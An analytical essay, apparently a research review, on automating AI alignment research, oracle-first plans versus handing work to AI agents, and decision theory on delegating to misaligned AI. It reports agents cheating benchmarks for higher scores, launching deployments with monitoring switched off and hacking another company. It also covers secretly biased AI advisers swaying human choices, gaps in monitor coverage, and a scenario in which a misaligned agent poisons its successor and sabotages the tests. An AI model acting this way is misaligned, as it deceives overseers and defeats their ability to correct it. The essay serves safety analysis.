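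Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents repeatedly revised their methods after seeing the scores, which the people could not do. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, so part of it is luck. If all 150 were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points too high.

They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the best methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips, which is less than the $1,200 one person would earn for the full eight hours.

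Starting from a human idea did not help the agents much either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 30 runs that began with one did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in both groups had read the survey of earlier research, so the experiment tested only who should choose the direction, not whether agents could manage without human research.

### Two questions without a score

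Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that no program can grade. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet published, gave them to agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

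Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and rented chips. Both did essentially all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers praised the literature searches and found the initial hypotheses reasonable, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The persona agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration across three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The detector agent tried six approaches in its first fourteen hours and dropped each after small experiments. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unused.

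The agents could also ask their own AI reviewer for criticism. It never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. This gives some support to Leike's view that checking research is easier than producing it, since AI systems could recognise poor research that they could not improve. But both papers were poor, so the experiment could not show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

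Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of the core team were known for thinking runaway AI progress unlikely. They repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. A stronger model might do better, but they could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

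### Questions that nobody can score

The agents' clear successes were on tasks that could be scored automatically. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because they could be scored this way. An oracle-first team could use similar agents to make its system less sycophantic or harder to trick. But the team most needs to know whether an agent will stay loyal once people can no longer correct it, and no benchmark measures that.

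Chen and colleagues accept that without a benchmark their agents have nothing to optimise. They suggest using the failures of earlier generations of models to train a forecaster that predicts which new failures the next generation will have. This could help with problems that grow gradually, but it would help less with loyalty after a handover, because the forecaster would have learned only from models that people could correct.

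*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the lack of a score for alignment research is dangerous even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. If researchers find no solution, they at least know they have failed. But they might also produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and then trust the next system because of that research. An honest oracle could mislead its team in the same way.

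By this standard, the two rejected papers were fairly safe failures, because experts saw the faults. A more capable agent might write a paper with a single fault that its reviewers miss. Better-looking research therefore does not show that the danger has fallen, unless people also become better at judging research.

### How much companies have passed to AI

In the Apollo report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" to mean a company's gradual delegation of AI research and development to its own agents. The report divides this process into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. The handoff is complete when no person takes part. At first it falls short of a handover, because the company can still take the work back.

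Companies have handed over the work itself more than anything else. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic rates its research and development work on a scale from 0, where AI takes no part, to 5, where it works alone. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The share of work Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

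By November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 working days of agent time for every day of human work, up from 3.1 in mid-August. Agent time is a poor measure of progress, since an agent can spend days on something useless. *Research acceleration* (2026) also reported that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

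Competition encourages companies to delegate the remaining human steps, including review, because those steps increasingly limit how fast work gets done. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for human input. If a project takes ten days, eight of them spent waiting for people, making the agent twice as fast saves one day, while halving the wait saves four.

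### What people still review

AI monitors now read most of what the agents do and pass a small fraction of it to people for review. At Anthropic, they flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors sent between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its coding agents' work for human review. Pistillo and colleagues therefore estimate that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity.

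This figure counts only dedicated safety review, not a researcher reading code that she asked an agent to write, and the Anthropic part covers only its most-used internal platform. The monitors first look for worrying transcripts, so the 50 transcripts are not a random sample. This makes human review more useful than the percentage suggests, but if the monitors miss something, safety reviewers are very unlikely to find it.

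Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, and report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. Even a working monitor can raise more flags than people can review. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, people reading 50 a week would need nearly two years to clear them. A company could presumably read faster in an emergency, but in one OpenAI incident the main delay came after review began. The monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

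People still make most of the important decisions, including the overall direction of research and whether to train, release or pause a system. However, in one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment and people only chose the direction.

Someone who formally approves a decision may be following an AI's advice without much thought. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so the agents probably influenced fewer choices than that. A team that reads an oracle's advice about agent design would be open to the same influence.

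Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the problem by giving reviewers deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. American airport security does something similar by showing screeners images of fictitious weapons. An oracle-first team could test its reviewers by planting faults in agent designs, though this would only show whether they catch faults that people already know how to make.

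### The dates that companies expect

Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, citing a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and OpenAI's September post. But OpenAI set a more limited goal in that post, which is to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. The company also reported that, by its own measurements, it now had an automated "research intern" that can work under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

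Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. That would hand some decisions to AI, but people would still supervise. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that no AI can yet design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and that such an AI is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. These statements are good evidence that the companies expect to be able to delegate much more by 2028, but weaker evidence that they plan to remove people altogether.

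### Reasons and safeguards

OpenAI's main safety argument for automating research is similar to the argument for oracle-first plans. An automated AI researcher can also work on alignment, and OpenAI hopes it would help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI agents. It also expects cheaper intelligence to benefit people generally. But it says that it does not know how to get safely all the way to an aligned AI that improves itself, and that alignment research may not keep up with more capable models.

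OpenAI promises to slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough. In the summer of 2026, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It later restarted some work under stricter controls. The pause shows that OpenAI could still take work back from its agents, so it had not yet made a full handover.

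The restrictions that followed also led researchers to use other models more. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its newest class of model, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Increased use of other models made up about 85 per cent of the loss. If a company limited its best model to answering questions, its researchers might also move their experiments to models that could still act.

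Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but has not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want every company to publish a list of the decisions that require human approval, and to report any case in which an agent made one of them itself.

### When an AI trains its successor

Pistillo and colleagues are most worried about what they call a *misalignment cycle*, in which a company unknowingly gives a misaligned agent part of the work of building the next model. The agent influences the training so that the successor has similar faults or a back door, and it sabotages the tests that would reveal them. The company then uses the successor to build the next generation, and each misaligned model is more capable than the one before.

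If each new model had a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a hidden fault, and every later model inherited it, the chance of a fault after five generations would be about 23 per cent. Good tests could catch the fault in any generation and stop it from being passed on. But models are getting better at hiding misalignment, and a misaligned AI may do poor safety research that looks sound.

Chen and colleagues tried a small, controlled version of this step. They had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version had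 already received some alignment training, so only part of its score is due to Sonnet 5's work. The score also covers only the ten failures.

Of the recent experiments, this one looks most like an oracle's answer turned into an agent. Sonnet 5 produced a set of documents that people could in principle read in full before using. At two minutes each, 2,400 examples would take 80 hours. But Pistillo and colleagues list poisoned training data among the ways a misaligned agent could corrupt its successor, and a reader might not recognise such data.

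Bengio's warning about untrusted AIs that design their successors applies here. The companies can answer that they monitor their agents and score the results with tests, but a model could do well on all ten failures and still have a back door that no test triggered. The cheating that Chen and colleagues caught was aimed at better scores, and they reported no attempt to corrupt a model. This offers some reassurance about current agents but little evidence about more capable ones with aims of their own.

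An oracle-first plan would have used a restricted system at this point, but the companies have largely skipped that first stage. The agents Chen and colleagues built can search the web, keep notes between sessions and work for up to two days to raise a score. These abilities go well beyond those of the system Leike had in mind in 2022. The agents also carry out the training methods they propose, so the plan's asking stage and its conversion step happen together.

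The agents had an advantage over the 28 human researchers because they could keep trying. The researchers each gave one answer and never learned how it had scored, which put them in roughly the position of an oracle. People could run an oracle's proposals and report the results back to it, but they would have to do this about 150 times per failure to match the agents' search. They would then be carrying out an agent's actions for it, in the loop that Bengio's group warned about.

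Some restrictions, however, may do little harm to performance. When Chen and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access in a run on sycophancy, they detected no loss of performance, but removing the literature survey lowered the score by nearly nine points. A team could perhaps collect the research its agents need and then disconnect them, though Chen and colleagues ran each of these conditions only once.

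## When a handover is worth its risk

People often delegate decisions to someone whose interests differ from their own because that person knows more or can do more. A client, for example, relies on a financial adviser despite fees she would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025) examines when the same reasoning justifies delegating to an AI that is only partly aligned. It finds that delegating some decisions can be sensible even if the AI's values are some way off, but that delegating every decision requires them to be almost exactly right.

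### Accuracy, values and reach

Their theory concerns a *principal*, the person who decides whether to let an AI choose for her. She has to consider the AI's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its value alignment (how closely its aims match hers) and its reach (which problems and options it can access but she cannot). She is uncertain about all three.

Their simplest example has two possible states of the world, which the principal thinks equally likely. To fit it to an oracle-first plan, suppose that an agent design is either sound or flawed. The principal gains 1 if she accepts a sound design or rejects a flawed one, and loses 1 if she gets it wrong. Choosing for herself, she can expect

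0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

The AI shares the principal's values and knows more than she does, though it is never certain. If the design is sound, the AI puts the probability of soundness at 80 per cent, expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from accepting, and accepts. If the design is flawed, the AI puts that probability at only 10 per cent, expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 from accepting, and rejects. It chooses correctly in both states, so delegating is worth 1 to the principal.

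She would do at least as well by delegating any other decision about these two states, because she *totally trusts* the AI. This means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity X to be at least t, she expects the same:

E(X | the AI expects X to be at least t) ≥ t, for every X and every t.

Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal who shares an AI's values should be willing to delegate every decision to it if and only if she totally trusts it. Herrmann and colleagues think people can rarely trust anyone this much.

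Now suppose that the AI in this example also gains a bonus of 1 whenever the principal accepts a design, perhaps because it wants successors. For a flawed design, it expects −0.8 + 1 = 0.2 from accepting and 0.8 from rejecting. It still rejects the design, so its misalignment does no harm here. With a bonus of 2, it would accept every design, and the principal would do no better than by guessing, even though the AI's beliefs would be as accurate as before.

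Even the smaller bonus leads the AI to accept a flawed design when less is at stake. If a right choice earns only half a point and a wrong one loses half a point, the AI expects −0.4 + 1 = 0.6 from accepting the design and 0.4 from rejecting it.

### Why delegating everything is so demanding

Herrmann and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the principal learns exactly what the AI believes and wants. She should be willing to delegate every decision to it only if the AI shares every preference she then has between options. She must also agree with the AI about which events are more probable, or at least not think the opposite.

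The proof turns a single disagreement into a decision that the principal should not delegate. Suppose that, on learning the AI's beliefs and values, she would choose option A where the AI would choose B. She then faces a choice between A and B that matters only if the AI has those beliefs and values. If she delegates it, she will get the option she likes less whenever the choice matters. The theorem assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values and that options can be combined freely in this way. The AI in the two-state example is not certain of its own beliefs, because it gives some probability to a state in which it would believe something else.

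Limited delegation is easier to justify. In another of their examples, the principal will be able to bet on rain, which she thinks is as likely as not. She knows that the AI puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent on days when it will rain and 40 per cent on days when it won't. Suppose the bet is a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If the ticket costs 0.5, the AI buys it only on days when it will rain. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the AI decide as by deciding without its help.

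But she does better still if the AI tells her its forecast and she decides. When a ticket costs 0.9, the AI never buys. She would buy on hearing "60 per cent", because she knows the AI is too cautious and that this forecast means it will rain. People who consult an oracle can correct for its known faults in this way, but they lose that ability when they hand over the decision.

Access to better options can make up for an agent's poor alignment. Herrmann and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with the same beliefs and values, who may open boxes that contain gains or losses. Alice can reach three boxes and averages about 0.67 a box by opening only those worth opening. Bob can also reach two better boxes, and averages 1.9. Alice should let Bob play for her even if he charges a fee of 1. She might even gain by delegating to someone who wanted her to lose, if the worst of his options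 were better than the best of hers.

An AI's greater reach can also make delegation much worse. The AI may be able to manipulate people in ways that no human can, or get into high-stakes negotiations that its principal would never have faced. The principal might be wrong to delegate even to an AI whose choices she would endorse in any given situation, because it would face worse situations than she would.

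### Consulting an oracle and handing over

When a team asks an oracle how to design an agent, it accepts the oracle's opinion on one subject. This delegation is limited only if people really do choose whether to act on that opinion. Anthropic's trial with secretly biased AI advisers suggests that a team might formally approve a design that the oracle had in effect chosen.

A handover is close to universal delegation. The agent will face decisions that nobody listed in advance, and people will not be able to reverse its mistakes. By the theorem, an agent aligned well enough to run a laboratory's experiments may be far from aligned enough for a handover.

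A defender of handover can reply that the theorem's standard is too strict because it counts every decision anyone could construct, including strange ones that will never arise. Herrmann and colleagues themselves propose a weaker test, in which the principal compares her expected results over the decisions she would probably face with those over the decisions the AI would probably face. A slightly misaligned but far more capable agent could pass it.

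This reply works for tasks whose range people know. It is much weaker for an autonomous superintelligence, because the agent's own actions would partly determine which decisions it faced. An agent that wanted successors, like the AI with the bonus, would tend to create opportunities to build them, and those are the decisions on which its values differ from the team's. The team also could not estimate the likely results by trial and error. Herrmann and colleagues show that a principal can learn whom to delegate to by trying both options many times, but they say this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

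They also assume that both parties maximise their expected gain, which people and neural networks often fail to do. They think real systems would be harder to trust than the ones in their theorem, where the principal at least knows that the AI reasons consistently.

### When AI help lowers the risk

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of AI. In the other, help from safe AI makes people better at controlling the next systems, so they can safely use more capable ones. Using AI reduces the danger if the safety loop stays ahead of the capability loop or gives people the means to slow it down.

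The best time to get AI help with safety is what Carlsmith calls the *sweet spot*, when the systems can greatly improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions that people have taken. After that comes the *spicy zone*, in which the systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to want to. Restricting a powerful system to answering questions is one way to stay in the sweet spot for longer, whereas a handover means deliberately leaving it. Carlsmith warns that any AI able to help enough might already be too dangerous, or that developers might pass through the sweet spot too quickly to use it.

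For alignment research in particular, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sets three conditions:

- People must be able to evaluate the research, including the parts that they can't test by experiment or formal proof.
- The AIs must not be *scheming*, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Otherwise people must be able to get good work out of them anyway.
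- Developers must supply enough time, computing power, data and staff.

To meet the condition about evaluation, he proposes automating experimental research first, since people have a good record of judging it, and then using it to study how well people can judge other kinds of research. For example, developers could train an AI without showing it recent results in string theory, then ask physicists from other fields to recover those results with the AI's help. If the physicists succeeded, that would be evidence that people can use an AI to find the truth in a field they cannot judge for themselves. Developers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether readers with AI assistance found them.

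A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubted that experiments settle as much as this. They had found two very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10, and repeating the experiments would confirm both. They thought one method rested on a mistaken assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith replied that people could probably test that explanation once an AI had suggested it. The commenter answered that people can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing.

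An oracle-first team's design may fail because of something nobody thought to mention. Carlsmith's proposed tests would measure how often reviewers catch planted mistakes, and it would be useful to plant omissions too.

Carlsmith also separates automating alignment research from *hand-off*, when people no longer meaningfully help ensure that the research is safe or good. AIs could do all the research without a hand-off if people still read it and stepped in only when they saw a problem. In the comments he said that hand-off need not happen until people can no longer contribute to safety or quality, and that its timing would depend on practical trade-offs. An oracle-first team could apply the same test before a handover by checking which problems its own reviewers still catch.

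### A calculation with assumed numbers

In a simple model, how much the reviewers catch determines whether an oracle-first plan is worth its risk. The numbers here are illustrative assumptions that nobody has measured.

Suppose a team that builds an agent immediately has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it builds an oracle first, the oracle has a 2 per cent chance of doing catastrophic harm before conversion, and a rival has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during the delay. Half of the oracle's designs are flawed, and launching a flawed one is always catastrophic. The team checks each design before using it. The check always passes a sound design and catches a flawed one with probability *c*. If the check rejects a design, the oracle supplies another, which again has a 50 per cent chance of being flawed.

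If *c* is 80 per cent, then out of 100 designs all 50 sound ones pass, along with 10 of the 50 flawed ones. One passing design in six is flawed, so conversion carries a risk of about 17 per cent. In general, if a proportion *q* of designs is flawed, the risk at conversion is

q(1 − c) / (1 − qc).

To avoid catastrophe altogether, the team has to get through all the stages:

0.98 × 0.90 × 0.833 = 0.735.

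The total risk is therefore about 27 per cent, roughly half that of building directly. If the team has no working check, conversion carries the full 50 per cent risk and the total is 56 per cent. Building the agent at once would have been safer, because the delay added risk without making conversion safer. The two plans are equally dangerous when the check catches about 24 per cent of flawed designs.

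That is a low bar, but it assumes an honest oracle. Suppose instead that the oracle has a 20 per cent chance of being deceptive, and that a deceptive oracle always supplies a flawed design that passes the check. If the check catches 80 per cent of ordinary flaws, the risk at conversion doubles to 33 per cent and the total risk rises to 41 per cent. The check now has to catch about 59 per cent of ordinary flaws before the plan is safer than building directly.

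| Ordinary flawed designs caught | Total risk, honest oracle | Total risk, 20 per cent chance of deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 65% |
| Half | 41% | 53% |
| 80 per cent | 27% | 41% |
| All | 12% | 29% |

Even a check that catches every honest mistake leaves a 29 per cent risk if deception always gets past it. With the 80 per cent check, the plan is worse than building directly if the chance of deception exceeds about 32 per cent.

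### Where the safety comes from

In this model, half of the oracle's designs are flawed, the same proportion as the team's, so all the safety comes from the check. An oracle that designed better agents would also help. If only a quarter of its designs were flawed, the total would be 34 per cent even with no check, but a team that never checked the designs would have little reason to believe the proportion was that low.

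The most serious objection to the comparison is that a team that builds directly could check its designs too. If its check also caught 80 per cent of flawed designs, its risk would be 17 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the oracle-first plan. The oracle is worth building only if it improves the designs, or if the team needs the oracle or the extra time to check them well. If a team could already catch half of the flawed designs without an oracle, its direct risk would be 33 per cent, and an oracle period would reduce that risk only if it raised the share caught above about 68 per cent.

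The oracle might help by finding tests, writing analysis tools or pointing out weaknesses in a design. But even an honest oracle that makes mistakes in a design may repeat them when it advises on how to test that design.

Adding checks therefore helps only if they catch different flaws. Two checks that each catch half of the flawed designs will together catch 75 per cent if their failures are independent, which gives a total risk of 29 per cent with an honest oracle. If both miss the same designs, the second adds nothing and the total risk stays at 41 per cent. A team might do better with a weak check by outside reviewers than with a stronger one based on the oracle's own reasoning.

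Rejecting good designs also adds risk, because each rejection gives another flawed design a chance to get through the check. If the 80 per cent check also rejected half of the sound designs, the risk at conversion would rise from 17 to 29 per cent. Leike thought a team could tolerate rejecting good designs as long as it never accepted a bad one, but a real check will sometimes accept a bad one.

Extra time spent on checking is worthwhile up to a point. Suppose that a longer delay raises the risk from rivals from 10 to 20 per cent. If the extra checking raises the share of flawed designs caught from 50 to 80 per cent, the total risk falls from 41 to 35 per cent. If it only raises the share from 80 to 90 per cent, the total risk rises from 27 to 29 per cent.

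The model leaves out unwise requests, which even a sound design would carry out. It also uses a single value of *c* for every flaw, but the right value could be close to zero for disloyalty that appears only after a handover, even if reviewers catch nearly all other flaws.

### Never converting

A team that cannot check the designs well enough could keep the oracle and never build the agent. It could put off that decision until it has asked for one design and checked it, and stop if the design fails. With the 80 per cent check, stopping there would lower the total risk of the plan's own stages from 27 to 21 per cent. But in 40 per cent of cases the team would have no agent and would still face its rivals.

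*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, another of Carlsmith's essays, counts a decision never to build superintelligent agents as *avoiding* the problem. If people also give up the main benefits of superintelligence, he calls the outcome "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if necessary. But they might get many of the benefits without such an agent. The benefit he cares most about is help with the transition to advanced AI, such as advice on making the next systems safe, on cooperation between governments and on what to do next. An oracle could give much of this help in writing, but people would have to act on it themselves, which would be slow, and the oracle could not respond quickly to a hostile agent that somebody else had built.

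The risk of waiting depends mainly on rivals. Suppose the 10 per cent risk from rivals recurs each year until a sound agent ends it. A team that converts after a year, with the 80 per cent check and an honest oracle, runs a total risk of 27 per cent. A team that never converts runs a total risk of 12 per cent over one year, 21 per cent over two and 29 per cent over three, so waiting is safer for only about two and a half years. If a treaty cut the risk from rivals to 1 per cent a year after the first year, waiting would stay safer for about another 18 years, and the team could use that time to improve its checks.

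Whether rivals would also wait depends partly on what they expect others to do. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, and if the other does, it is 60 per cent. If neither rushes, it is 10 per cent, and the two share influence. If the other country is rushing, you should rush too, because that lowers the chance of extinction and gains you influence. If it is waiting, rushing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points.

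Suppose you value a world led by your country at 1 and extinction at 0. If the other country waits, rushing is worth 0.5 to you, and waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared world. Waiting is then better if you value the shared world at more than about 0.56. If the shared world's value is halfway between that of a world you lead and one your rival leads, waiting is better unless you value a world led by your rival less than about a ninth as much as one you lead. Each country can therefore do best by waiting as long as it expects the other to wait.

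A company or country can also slow down alone. It can do so for as long as its lead lasts, or it can drop out of the race and publish safety research while others continue. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns that enforcing collective restraint may concentrate power or favour authoritarian states. His game also assumes that both sides believe in the risk. A government that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever others do. An oracle could forecast the danger for such a government, but the government would have to trust an oracle built by its rival.
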